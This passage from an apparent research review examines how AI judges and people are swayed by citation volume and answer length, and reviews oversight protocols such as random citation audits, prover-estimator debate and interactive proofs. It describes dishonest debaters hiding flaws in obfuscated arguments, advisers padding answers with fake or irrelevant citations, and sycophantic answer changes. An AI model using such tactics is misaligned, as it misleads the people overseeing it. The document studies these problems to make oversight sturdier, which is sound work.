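The measure also counts changed verdicts without showing their direction. A judge that lowered an answer's rating because of a fake reference would score as badly as one that raised it. Ye and colleagues describe a judge that explicitly favored answers with citations, but one example doesn't show how often that happened.

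### When references lowered the score

Feuer and colleagues found that adding references to a small Llama model's answers made the judge, GPT-4o-mini, rate them lower. They tested two ways of adding them. In the first, they gathered real references on 11 broad subjects, such as web development, and put a matching list at the end of each answer. In the second, they found five to seven references related to GPT-4's answer to the same question and spread them through the Llama model's answer in a formal academic style.

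The first method cut the model's score by 49% and the second by 48%. In many cases, the judge's stated reason for the lower score was that the citations were "unnecessary". Feuer and colleagues conclude that AI judges resist common tricks like these. But a judge that nearly halves an answer's score because of its references is still responding to them. It would also penalise a correct answer with more sources than it rated necessary.

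The percentages probably make the drop look larger than it was. The score is how often a model's answers beat a stronger model's, and elsewhere in the paper a similar Llama model scores only 4.3%. If the score in this test started near that level, the references lowered it by about two percentage points. Also, when answers lose nearly every comparison, few comparisons are close enough for references to change the result.

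The two papers may not really disagree, since the 2024 test of six judges counted changes in either direction. If references did help in one and hurt in the other, several differences could explain it:

- **The judge.** GPT-4o-mini was not among the six judges that Ye and colleagues tested, and those six differed greatly from one another.
- **The instructions.** The test that Feuer and colleagues used normally tells the judge to write its own answer first and to value conciseness, which would make a list of sources look like clutter. In an example from Ye and colleagues, the judge weighed helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and depth, and a reference could seem to add depth.
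- **The references.** One invented book with a page number can look as though it supports a particular statement. A list on a general subject doesn't, even if every item is real.

Choosing more closely related references hardly reduced the loss, which is some evidence against the third explanation. But those references matched GPT-4's answer and may have fitted the Llama model's answer poorly. To find the cause, researchers would have to give the same judge both kinds of reference under both sets of instructions.

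Neither experiment tested real references that look relevant, like the warfarin patient's twenty papers, and neither varied the number of references while keeping everything else the same.

### Length

To test length, Ye and colleagues used 500 pairs of answers, mostly to mathematics and science questions, in which one answer was better. They had GPT-4-Turbo lengthen the worse answer without improving it. Judges changed their verdicts more often after this than when they judged the original pair a second time, by between 2 percentage points (GPT-4o) and 11 (Qwen2).

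GPT-4o was the judge least affected by length but one of the most affected by references. This suggests that the two cues affect judges separately, although the difference could also come from the questions used in each test. A judge can easily ignore padding when one solution is plainly worse, but has less basis for choosing when two answers to an open question are about equally good.

As the answers grew longer, verdicts changed more often, but some judges came to prefer the padded answers and others to dislike them.

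Feuer and colleagues tested the opposite change. They took answers from a model that did well on the same test and altered them in several ways, again with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Making the answers as short as possible cut the score by 63%, while changing one important fact in each cut it by only 13%.

This looks like a strong preference for length, since the judge had been instructed not to favour longer responses, though the shortened answers had also lost tips, comments and explanations that a reader might want. The comparison with factual errors is more worrying. In one long answer about building a chatbot, the false statement was a single line of advice about data formats, and a judge could miss it and give the answer a high score.

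In a related test, four AI judges gave several models' answers an overall score and a score on each of five criteria. Across the models, the overall score correlated almost perfectly with style, and its average correlation was 0.96 with completeness, 0.88 with correctness and 0.11 with conciseness. The judges seem to have rewarded answers that looked complete and well written, even though correctness was the first criterion on their list.

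### True and false claims with a citation attached

In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) used claims known to be true or false, so they could tell whether a changed verdict was worse. Their benchmark, AuthorityBench, pairs both true and false claims with both real and invented citations. It has 220,564 prompts on general knowledge, science, law and medicine, and the researchers tested seven models.

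These models were answering prompts, so the benchmark doesn't test judges directly. But they did have to accept or reject a claim that cited a source they couldn't open.

The main measure is the hallucination rate, the share of replies marked as hallucinated, excluding the few in which the tested model refused to answer. Accepting a false claim or denying a true one counts as a hallucination. A separate AI model, which had the correct label for each claim, marked every reply. Two human annotators per reply checked a sample of 1,500, and the AI's labels agreed well with theirs.

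The table shows the rate for true claims, based on about 15,000 prompts per model.

| Model | True claim, no citation | True claim, invented citation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 17.6% | 37.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.1% | 47.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 12.5% | 22.7% |
| Phi-4 Mini | 35.9% | 40.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 20.0% | 24.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.0% | 16.3% |

Every model made more errors on true claims when they came with an invented citation. The paper says this combination produced the highest error rate in every model, but its own figures contradict this for Gemma 3 4B and DeepSeek V3.2. Both had higher error rates on false claims without a citation, at 42.2% and 19.4% respectively.

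Invented citations seem to have made some models more likely to reject claims, whether true or false. They lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's error rate on false claims by 6.5 points, from 17.0% to about 10.5%. If its errors were mostly rejecting true claims and accepting false ones, it accepted fewer false claims, and its acceptance of true claims fell from 68% to about 53%. Llama and GPT-5.4 mini changed in the same directions. If citations had simply made claims more convincing, the models would have accepted more of both kinds.

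Khurana and colleagues mostly attribute their results to authority, though they also suggest that a citation may prompt some models to examine a false claim more closely. With citations, the two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini made more errors on both true and false claims, so neither trust in citations nor suspicion of them is enough to explain the results. Citations did not significantly affect how DeepSeek judged false claims.

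Another possible explanation for the rise in errors on true claims is that a reply counted as a hallucination if it treated the invented source as real, even if it accepted the true claim. This is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because real citations also raised the error rate on true claims in six of the seven models, by up to 15.6 points.

The effect was largest for general knowledge claims and smallest for legal claims. In general knowledge, Llama and Claude Haiku 4.5 were wrong about more than 77% of true claims that had an invented citation. Even the real citations in this category came from unrelated publications, because the claims came from Wikipedia and the benchmark had no academic sources for them.

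The prestige of the source made almost no difference, with invented articles having about the same effect whether the journal was obscure or famous. The wording mattered more, and opening with "According to [source]" was usually the riskiest format. Each prompt had a single citation, so the benchmark can't show whether twenty would have more effect than one.

### Objections that cite a source

A citation can also come from someone who disagrees with the model. In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) asked AI models mathematical and medical questions, then objected to their answers. The weakest of the four levels of objection said only that the answer was wrong. The second added a claim of expertise, the third a made-up justification, and the fourth a fake citation.

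Models most often switched from a right answer to a wrong one when the objection included citations, and from a wrong answer to a right one when the objection was the simplest kind. The effect of citations was clear for ChatGPT-4o and Claude Sonnet but not significant for Gemini.

The citation may not have caused that harm, because each level keeps everything from the levels below. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* that when the objection came after the model's answer, only the two stronger levels proposed an alternative answer. It is easier to talk a model into a particular wrong answer if the objection names it.

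In tests on small open models, naming an answer in the weakest objection raised the share of Llama 3.1 8B's replies that matched it by 49.5 percentage points. Part of this rise comes from the measure, because a model that abandons its answer when none is suggested may choose a different wrong one, which doesn't count as a match. The two strongest levels of objection already named an answer, and naming it again made little difference.

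Only the step from the third level to the fourth adds a citation and nothing else. The four levels together better test volume as a whole, because each adds apparent support without adding real evidence.

The results may differ for newer models. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, repeated the fake-citation level with GPT-5.6-Luna. One grader marked 93 of 400 cases (23%) as sycophantic and another marked only 40 (10%), so the estimate depends heavily on the grader. Both counts also include changes from wrong to right answers, so neither measures how often the citation did harm. Pulipaka and colleagues criticise the original test for treating every changed answer as sycophancy, even when the model had good reason to change it.

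### Do people and AI judges make the same mistakes?

AI judges and people often agree about which models are better. Feuer and colleagues compared how several tests ranked eight leading models. An AI-judged ranking had a correlation of 0.81 with one based on people's votes, but only 0.51 with LiveBench, a test with known correct answers. The human ranking's correlation with LiveBench was 0.65. This could be because people and AI judges share a taste for style, but they may also agree because both recognise good answers. With only eight models, the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.81 is also wide, from about 0.25 to 0.96.

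The evidence on references gives less reason to substitute AI judges for human ones, or the reverse. In the experiments by Ding and colleagues and by Li and Aral, people trusted answers slightly more when they had citations. Fake references changed many of ChatGPT's verdicts but hardly any of GPT-4-Turbo's, and GPT-4o-mini rated answers lower when they had real references. A developer who tested a protocol with only one of these models could conclude that references were a serious problem, that they were no problem, or that they hurt the adviser who cited them, depending on the model.

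The results for length are a little more alike. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident, and the AI judge in Kenton and colleagues' training experiment favoured long critiques. But some of the judges that Ye and colleagues tested responded unfavourably to padding.

People and an AI judge could have the same error rate but make different errors. Suppose each accepts 40% of wrong answers. If the same answers fool both, requiring both to approve an answer still lets 40% of the wrong ones through. If their errors are independent, only 16% get through (0.4 × 0.4). The average error rates are the same in both cases, so researchers would need to give both judges the same answers and compare their verdicts one by one.

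## Should an oversight protocol limit evidence or check it?

People and AI models both respond to the volume of evidence, though not always in the same way, so changing the judge doesn't reliably remove the problem. Before the judge rules, a protocol can instead limit how much evidence an adviser presents, check whether it is sound, or make the adviser split a long case into pieces small enough to judge.

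### What a limit prevents and what it costs

A limit on words, quotes or citations stops an adviser from winning just by presenting more. An AI limited to human message length lost its lead over coached debaters, and Kenton and colleagues needed word limits to stop a critic from winning with ever longer messages. Limits are easy to enforce because software can count words and references. If every answer must include exactly three citations, the judge has no reason to prefer one for its number of citations.

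But a limit doesn't make the evidence any better. An adviser who has twenty irrelevant trials and room for three will pick the three that look most impressive.

A limit can also hurt the right answer. Suppose ten independent findings support it, each 1.5 times as likely to turn up if it is right as if it is wrong. A judge who starts at even odds would reach 98% confidence after seeing all ten, but only 77% under a limit of three. The loss is worse when each step of the case depends on the one before, because a judge who sees only three of ten steps has no proof. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes an extreme version, in which an AI may be able to confirm an answer with a short calculation, but an argument that a human could judge is too long for the AI to write out.

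A limit on citations might reduce one kind of bad citation and increase another. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, used an AI judge to assess 761,495 citations from ten AI models with web search. As the number of citations per answer rose, the share that misrepresented their sources fell from 35% to 28%, but the share from unsuitable kinds of source, such as a personal blog cited on a medical question, rose from 22% to 31%. These are only correlations, so a limit might not have either effect.

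### Why US courts exclude cumulative evidence

American courts can exclude evidence when one side offers too much of it. Federal Rule of Evidence 403, as printed in Justia's *2013 US Code* (2013), lets a court exclude relevant evidence if certain dangers substantially outweigh its value as proof. One of these dangers is "needlessly presenting cumulative evidence".

Kooker (2018), in *An Epistemological Argument Against Federal Rule of Evidence 403’s Cumulative Evidence Clause*, describes a drug-homicide trial in which the defendant wanted fifteen more witnesses to say that jailhouse informants already knew details of the victim's death. The judge refused to hear them because he or she decided that the defendant and one other witness had established the point, and the appeal court agreed.

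Courts allow this because repetitive proof wastes the time of judges and jurors, and because a party with more money or patience can use it to wear down an opponent. Kooker also cites a legal treatise which warns that as evidence piles up, each addition proves less and the risk of confusion grows. In a 2005 New Hampshire case, the plaintiffs' jury instructions said that the defendants' larger number of medical experts should carry no weight.

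Courts seem to exclude cumulative evidence mainly to save time. vLex's *§ 9.05 Rule 403 "Balancing"* separates evidence that jurors may be unable to assess rationally from evidence that merely takes up the court's time, and puts cumulative evidence in the second group. It adds that the word "substantially" tilts the rule towards letting evidence in. Rule 403 is therefore a better precedent for limiting evidence to save a reviewer's effort than for limiting it because volume misleads.

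It also differs from a word limit, because the trial judge considers what an item would add to a particular point. Courts disagree about how to decide this, and Kooker describes three approaches:

- **Little added proof.** One appeal court calls evidence cumulative if it adds very little to what is already there. It upheld the use of a witness's taped statement even though two officers had testified about it, because the tape had value of its own.
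- **Enough already.** Another court asks whether the jury has heard enough. In a self-defence case, the defendant and seven other witnesses had described an abusive relationship, and the trial judge barred one more.
- **No dispute.** Some courts have excluded further evidence for a point that nobody has challenged.

Kooker objects to the first two because they make the judge guess what the jurors already believe. A witness who seems redundant to the judge may be the one who convinces a juror. He would narrow or abolish the clause. An AI protocol would have the same problem, since whoever removes the "redundant" citations needs to know what would change the judge's mind.

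The third approach avoids this guesswork and would suit a debate. In the warfarin case, the opponent could concede that ibuprofen relieves back pain in people who take no blood thinners. The adviser would then have no reason to cite twenty trials showing it, and could cite evidence only on the disputed point, whether ibuprofen is safe to take with warfarin. A correct adviser would lose very little under this rule, because a conceded point needs no proof.

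### Verified quotes

Checking targets the quality of evidence rather than its quantity. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) describes an early system, GopherCite, that split the checking between software and people. The model put its quotes in a special format so that software could verify them, and human raters judged whether each quote supported the answer. The developers trained a reward model on these ratings and used it to choose among answers, to train the system further, and to let it decline to answer when the score was low.

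The software needs almost no computing power to catch invented quotes. But the debate experiments showed that an adviser can mislead by choosing verified quotes selectively. Human raters in GopherCite addressed part of this problem because they could reject a genuine quote that didn't support the answer. A rater who sees only the chosen passage still can't know what is on the next page or in other sources.

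A citation can also describe its source accurately when the source itself is unsuitable. In the data from Seo and colleagues, 30.6% of citations misrepresented their sources and 27.1% came from unsuitable kinds of source. These were mostly different citations, and the figures imply that about half of all citations had at least one of the two faults. A protocol that tested only faithfulness would therefore pass many citations that a careful reader would reject. GPT-5 had the lowest share of unsuitable sources of the ten models, at 8.0%, but 42.3% of its citations misrepresented their sources.

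### How well can software check support?

AI models can now do the work of GopherCite's raters, but their error rates vary a lot with the task.

The best results come from checking a claim against a particular page of a supplied document. *AtomCite* (2026) reports that its system caught between 97.3% and 98.6% of the errors that human annotators had confirmed. The only errors it missed were claims that the page partly supported. When people reviewed the cases where the system disagreed with automatically produced labels, they found that the label was wrong in 72.9% of them. An automated checker scored against poor labels can therefore look worse than it is.

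Legal answers are harder to check. *GANDR* (2026) compared an AI audit with two human annotators on 131 claims on which the annotators agreed. The audit flagged 87.5% of the claims that needed attention, and 80.2% of its flags were justified. But it named the same kind of fault as the annotators only 45.8% of the time, so it is more useful for finding faulty claims than for identifying what is wrong with them. The annotators saw only claims that the tool had extracted from the answers, so the 87.5% doesn't account for errors in claims the tool missed.

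AI evaluators agree with people even less often on long research reports. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), researchers agreed with an AI evaluator 75% of the time on whether a citation supported its claim, and 69% of the time on whether the claim was fully supported. When one system whose claims confused the researchers was excluded, agreement rose to 81% and 75%.

Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, tested eight AI judges on a report into which they had inserted errors and misleading citations. One altered claim described a Taylor series as a finite sum and cited a calculus textbook, which is relevant but describes the series as infinite. Of the 624 citations, only 18.4% supported their claims.

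The judges scored between 0.65 and 0.75 on F1, which combines the share of accepted citations that were good with the share of good citations that were accepted. If a judge with a score of 0.75 wrongly accepted as many citations as it wrongly rejected, it would accept about 86 of the 115 good citations and 29 of the 509 bad ones. It would reject 94% of the bad citations, but a quarter of the citations it accepted would be bad.

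The direction of a checker's errors matters most when its verdicts are used as a training reward. Accepting bad citations trains the model to write more of them, and rejecting good ones trains it to avoid citing. Leung and colleagues found that judges with similar F1 scores differed widely in these error rates. More expensive judges weren't reliably better, and on factual support the differences between all eight judges were within the margin of error.

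Leung and colleagues also cite an earlier benchmark of 14 models, in which the accuracy of factual support fell by about 42% as searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150. Checking may therefore matter most for the answers that look most thoroughly researched.

### Checking a random sample

Checking all the evidence can be too much work, especially for a person. In Ding and colleagues' trial, readers left to themselves checked citations in only 9.8% of the cited answers. A protocol could require an auditor to check a few citations chosen at random.

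Suppose an answer has 40 citations, 8 of them unsupported, and the auditor checks 5. The probability that all five are good is

(32/40) × (31/39) × (30/38) × (29/37) × (28/36) ≈ 0.31

so the audit finds at least one bad citation 69% of the time. The table gives the same probability for other cases.

| Citations checked out of 40 | 8 are bad | 4 are bad | 1 is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 69% | 43% | 12.5% |
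| 10 | 92% | 70% | 25% |
| 20 | 99.8% | 95% | 50% |

A small audit usually finds widespread padding but will probably miss a single false citation. If only one of 40 citations is false, an auditor would have to check 38 to have a 95% chance of finding it.

A clean result is weak evidence that the whole list is sound. Checking five citations and finding them all good is 3.3 times as likely if the list is sound as if 8 citations are bad, but only 1.14 times as likely as if one is bad. An auditor who thought a sound list and a list with one bad citation equally likely would go from 50% to only 53% confident that the list is sound.

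One bad citation for a crucial claim can matter more than several for minor ones. If the warfarin answer cited 39 sound sources on back pain and misquoted one on drug interactions, the advice would be dangerous. Audits should therefore target the claims that the answer depends on. Suppose the answer depends on 8 of its 40 citations, and one of those 8 is bad. Checking 5 of the 8 at random would find the bad one 62.5% of the time, while checking 5 of all 40 at random would find it 12.5% of the time.

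The adviser shouldn't be the only one to choose which claims matter, since it could steer the auditor towards its strongest ones. An opponent has a better incentive to pick the weak ones. A few random checks would still help in case the opponent misses something.

Errors by the checker weaken the audit further. If the checker catches a bad citation 87.5% of the time, as in *GANDR*, the 69% chance of detection falls to 64%. If it also wrongly flags 5% of good citations, five checks will raise at least one false alarm for 23% of answers with no bad citations. A protocol that rejected an answer after any automated flag would reject many good ones, so a person should look at the flagged citation first.

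### Making padding a bad bet

For a model in training, an audit can also change what it pays to write. Earlier, a bonus of 0.02 per citation was enough to make a wrong answer with twenty citations score better than a right answer with one. A penalty for each failed check removes the gain from adding an unsupported citation if

share of citations checked × chance of catching a bad one × penalty > bonus per citation

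If the auditor checks one citation in eight and never misses a bad one, the penalty has to exceed 0.16. If it catches 87.5% of the bad citations it checks, the penalty has to exceed about 0.18. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the good citations it checks, the expected penalty is only about 0.001 per good citation, so the model would still gain from citing sources that support its claims.

The auditor needs to check a fixed share of citations, not a fixed number. If it always checks five, the expected number of failures is five whether a model includes 20 unsupported citations or 40. Going from 20 to 40 doubles the bonus from 0.40 to 0.80 without increasing the expected penalty. If the auditor instead checks one in eight, the expected number of failures also doubles, from 2.5 to 5.

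This penalty would discourage accurate but irrelevant citations, such as the twenty ibuprofen trials, only if the auditor also counted irrelevance as a failure. It is harder to judge automatically whether a citation is relevant than whether a claim matches the cited page.

### When nobody can find the flaw

An opponent may know that an argument is wrong but be unable to say where. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this in 2020 as the problem of obfuscated arguments, after running debates between people about physics questions. A dishonest debater could build a long argument in which each step looked plausible and neither side knew which step was false. The honest debater could say only that there must be a mistake somewhere. But a dishonest opponent could say the same about a long argument that was correct, so the judge could not tell the two situations apart.

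*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a large number that is the product of two primes. A quick mathematical test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime. The dishonest debater claims that it is, divides the possible factors into ranges and says that no range contains one. To refute this, the opponent would have to identify a range that contains a factor, which can be computationally infeasible even for a powerful AI.

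This is the same problem as in the audit with one bad citation, but on a larger scale. If a debater splits a claim into ten parts, each part into ten more, and each of those into ten again, there are 1,000 final steps. If one step is wrong and the opponent has to guess which, they will find it on average once in 1,000 debates, which is too rarely to train debaters to be honest.

### Prover-estimator debate

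Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the opponent's job so that it doesn't have to find the flaw. The debate goes as follows:

1. One AI, the prover, answers the question. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that the answer to the question is yes.
2. The prover splits its claim into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true together.
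4. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right. That subclaim then becomes the next claim to split.
5. In the last round, human judgement settles the claim.

The prover gains points for correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's error and loses points for getting it wrong. In the earlier rounds, the protocol measures the error by comparing the estimator's probability for a claim with what its probabilities for the subclaims imply. In the last round, it compares the estimator's probability with the human's ruling.

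Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither AI knows which. The estimator can say that the argument fails because exactly one subclaim is false, and give each one a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one for a human to rule on and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time. Its average gain is zero, so it can no longer benefit from a flaw that nobody can find.

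Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, in this protocol, an honest prover with a suitable argument can win against any estimator (completeness), and that some estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without using vastly more computing power (soundness). They also show that, under their assumptions, if training reaches the right kind of equilibrium, the resulting prover answers almost all questions correctly.

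Completeness depends on two assumptions. The prover must be able to answer every subclaim in its argument, and the argument must be stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims have only a small effect on the conclusion. Formally, if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε, where a smaller ρ means a more stable argument.

Their example is a claim that most studies find a drug effective. If two-thirds of the studies do, a sixth of all studies would have to be overturned to remove the majority, and ρ is 4. In a proof where every step is necessary, ρ equals the number of steps, because a single error breaks the proof.

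If the only available arguments are unstable, the protocol rejects them even when they are correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because it errs on the side of safety, and they suggest using machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims. The risk of rejecting correct arguments also counts against strict limits on evidence. An argument supported by several studies can still hold if one of them fails, though a court may see the additional studies as needlessly cumulative.

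The result is theoretical, and it guarantees good incentives on average, not a correct ruling in each debate. It assumes that human judgement in the last round is correct, so it doesn't address systematic human mistakes. Each claim can also have only a few subclaims, because the computation the estimator needs includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims. That factor is 64 for two subclaims, about 33,000 for five and about a billion for ten. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, which the July 2026 version corrects.

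### How many checks can a person do?

Each extra check is another chance for a person to make a mistake. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) includes these mistakes in its calculation. An interactive proof is a procedure from computer science in which a weak verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover. Here the verifier is a person and the prover is an AI model. The person asks for details and checks them, rejecting the claim at the first failed check and accepting it after enough checks pass.

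Let q be the highest probability that a correctly performed check passes a false claim, and c the lowest probability that the person performs the check correctly. In the worst case, every badly performed check passes, so a false claim passes one round with probability at most

1 − c × (1 − q)

Multiplying this figure over all the rounds gives an upper bound on the chance of accepting a false claim, whatever the AI says. For a true claim to be accepted, the AI must answer adequately (with probability at least a) and the person must check correctly in every round, so multiplying a × c over all the rounds gives a lower bound on the chance of accepting a true claim. Both bounds fall as the number of rounds rises.

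Zhang and colleagues apply this to an AI's multiplication of two 20-by-20 tables of numbers. The reviewer can redo the whole multiplication or use a quick random test that a wrong answer passes at most half the time. The reviewer aims to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones, with the same total effort however many checks there are. The figures below for four and six tests follow from Zhang and colleagues' formulas.

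| Method | False claims accepted, at most | True claims accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Redo the whole multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Four quick tests | 6.5% | 92.9% |
| Five quick tests | 3.3% | 91.1% |
| Six quick tests | 1.7% | 86.6% |

Five is the only number of tests that meets both targets. With four, too many false claims could get through. With six, the reviewer can put less effort into each test and has more chances to reject a true claim by mistake. But this result depends on how hard Zhang and colleagues assume each task is for a person. The full multiplication also meets both targets if they halve its assumed mental load.

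Repeated rounds help much less when each check covers only a small part of the claim. A conference schedule, for example, might have to meet 100 requirements, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once. If the reviewer draws one requirement at random each round and checks it correctly 90% of the time, the schedule must pass 332 checks before the upper bound on the chance of accepting a faulty one falls to 5%. A reviewer with that error rate would almost certainly reject a correct schedule long before then. Checking all 100 requirements once would be quicker, and would show whether the schedule was correct if the reviewer made no mistakes.

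The reviewer can still follow up on suspicious answers, as long as each round has a fixed chance of being a random check. Only the random checks count toward the guarantee, so a reviewer who asks more follow-up questions needs more rounds to reach the same bound.

Zhang and colleagues haven't tested the method on people, but they did report simulations in which one AI model questioned another, without the formal checks or the acceptance rule. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's right initial answers unchanged, and only 15% of its wrong ones. On the harder Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of the right answers and 32% of the wrong ones. The simulations suggest that when the problems are too hard for the verifier, asking a series of questions and getting plausible replies may not help it at all.

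Splitting an argument into steps can make the overall verdict unreliable. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments by Saunders and others (2020) in which each judge saw only one step. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied too much to combine into a reliable verdict.

The guarantee also requires checks with a known chance of exposing a false claim. For the schedule, the organiser can list every requirement before the AI says anything, and any conflict must break at least one of them. Nobody can write such a list for most medical questions.

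## Can judges or reward models be corrected for volume?

Limits and checks change the evidence that reaches the judge. A developer can instead correct how the judge, or a reward model trained on the judge's choices, weighs that evidence.

Such a correction can lower the false positive rate by making judges more sceptical, without making the answers they accept more reliable. In the first section's invented table, judges accepted 80% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones when the volume was high. Suppose a warning makes them reject a quarter of the answers they would have accepted, right and wrong alike. They now accept 60% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones. The false positive rate has dropped by 15 points, but an accepted answer is no more likely to be right than before, and accuracy on an even mix falls from 60% to 57.5%. To make accepted answers more reliable, a correction has to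 cut acceptance of wrong answers by a larger share than acceptance of right ones.

### Adjusting the scores

The usual statistical correction starts from the model already described for Search Arena:

log-odds that A beats B = θ_A − θ_B + β(z_A − z_B)

Here θ is a system's score, and z is the length, formatting or number of citations in its answer. Researchers estimate θ and β together, then rank the systems by θ alone. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) describes the result as what people would prefer if every answer had the same style.

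Suppose system A wins 70% of its contests with B when its answer has one unit more citations, and 45% when it has one unit fewer. The log-odds are 0.85 and −0.20. Their midpoint, 0.32, is A's real lead (θ_A − θ_B), and half the distance between them, 0.52, is β. If A has one unit more in nine contests out of ten and one unit fewer in the tenth, it wins 67.5% overall. With equal citations, its predicted win rate is 58%.

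In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (2024), Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang applied this method to a public site where people vote between two anonymous answers. They wanted to know why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. Adjusting for length and markdown (headings, lists and bold type) changed the ranking, and the site has shown the adjusted version by default since May 2025.

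*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) corrected for answer length in a benchmark where an AI judge compares answers. Proprietary models generally moved up because they often wrote shorter answers than open models. The benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Those voters also favour longer answers, so the closer agreement doesn't show that the AI judge became better at recognising correct answers.

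Correcting for length and formatting can erase a small lead in chatbot rankings. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had ten AI agents each train a chatbot from the same base model, and visitors voted on the chatbots' answers. The longer answer won 72% of the votes that picked a winner. NVIDIA's own chatbot, built from the same base model, scored 1,182 points against 1,161 for the best of the ten, which means it would win about 53% of votes between them. Adjusting for length and formatting left the two nearly level, at 1,095 and 1,094.

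The agents then received the votes on their own chatbots and had three more days to train. The table compares the estimated effect of each feature in the two rounds with the values that Chatbot Arena published in 2024.

| Feature | First round | Second round | Chatbot Arena, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.169 | 0.394 | 0.249 |
| List items | 0.294 | 0.222 | 0.031 |
| Headings | −0.007 | 0.117 | 0.024 |
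| Bold type | 0.223 | −0.007 | 0.019 |

Many of these estimates are imprecise, but Chatbot Arena's figure for list items lies well below the 95% intervals from both rounds. A developer therefore can't safely use a β estimated from a different group of voters.

The adjustment may also miss part of the effect of length. One agent's chatbot went from a median of 61 tokens per answer to 508, and its adjusted rating rose from 207 points below NVIDIA's chatbot to 35 below. The gain may have been real, since answers of 61 tokens may have been too short to help. But the model assumes that each step on its length scale has the same effect in every contest. If voters especially dislike very short answers, some of their preference for length will remain in the adjusted score.

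Across the ten chatbots, changes in human ratings had no clear relation to changes in benchmark scores (ρ = −0.19). With only ten chatbots, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.5.

### When better answers cite more

The adjustment assumes that the correlation between a feature and winning is a bias. If better answers do cite more evidence, the adjustment also removes part of the difference in quality.

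In the first section's example, 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones had twenty citations. If half of all answers are right, 60% of the heavily cited ones are right, compared with 20% of the others. Suppose that judges ignore citations, choose the right answer when only one is right, and otherwise toss a coin. They would still choose a heavily cited answer over a lightly cited one 70% of the time. Fitting the model to their choices would wrongly produce a strong preference for citations, and the adjustment would then penalise systems for citing more, even when they do so because they are right more often.

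Arena, which runs the voting site, acknowledges this problem in a related adjustment for positive wording. Its analysis is observational, and positively worded answers may also be better. Only an experiment that adds citations at random to the same answers, as Ding and colleagues did, can isolate the effect of the citations.

If z only counts citations, the adjustment also treats supporting and irrelevant citations alike. Using a separate term for each kind would require someone to check every citation first. On Search Arena, where an AI model did check them, the two kinds had almost the same coefficient. Huang and colleagues excluded contests with web search from their ratings because answers built on search results and citations differ in style from ordinary ones, so their adjustment doesn't cover citations.

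An adjusted ranking might help the warfarin patient choose a chatbot, but it can't show which of two particular answers is right. None of these leaderboard results compares judges' accuracy before and after adjustment, so there is no evidence yet that adjustment helps judges tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Reward models that ignore length

A reward model scores single answers, so a correction built into it can affect what a system learns to write. One approach adds a separate term for length while the reward model learns from people's choices, then drops that term when the model scores new answers. This approach has the same problem. If raters preferred longer answers for good reasons, the length term includes the effect of those reasons too, and dropping it removes that effect from the score.

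*RM-Bench* (2024) tests whether a reward model prefers a concise right answer to a verbose wrong one. Chatbots trained with reward models that did better on this test tended to be less biased towards length. This suggests that a better reward model can keep a preference for length out of training. But the longer answer in this comparison is always wrong, so a reward model that simply favoured short answers would also do well. Developers also need the reverse comparison, with a long right answer and a short wrong one.

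*WorldPM* (2025) found that adjusting for length mattered more than adjusting for markdown in tests of preference models, which do the same job as reward models. As training increased, the gap between adjusted and unadjusted results widened on test sets about subjective preferences, but stayed the same or narrowed on others. One possible reason is that subjective test sets reflect the raters' preference for longer answers. A model that learned to ignore length would then disagree with the raters more often and score lower.

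### Warning an AI judge

In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared two ways to reduce an AI judge's bias. One adds a warning about the bias to the judge's instructions, and the other asks the judge to critique its first verdict and then decide again. The researchers also tried a separate model, trained in earlier work to detect bias, as the critic.

The test of fake citations used 500 questions about common misconceptions, each with a right and a wrong answer. A Llama model added invented studies and academic language to the wrong answer and made the right one plain or casual. The table shows how often each judge chose the right answer.

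| Judge | Standard instructions | Warned about citations | Critiqued its own verdict | Critiqued by trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% | 81.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% | 77.6% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% | 61.8% |

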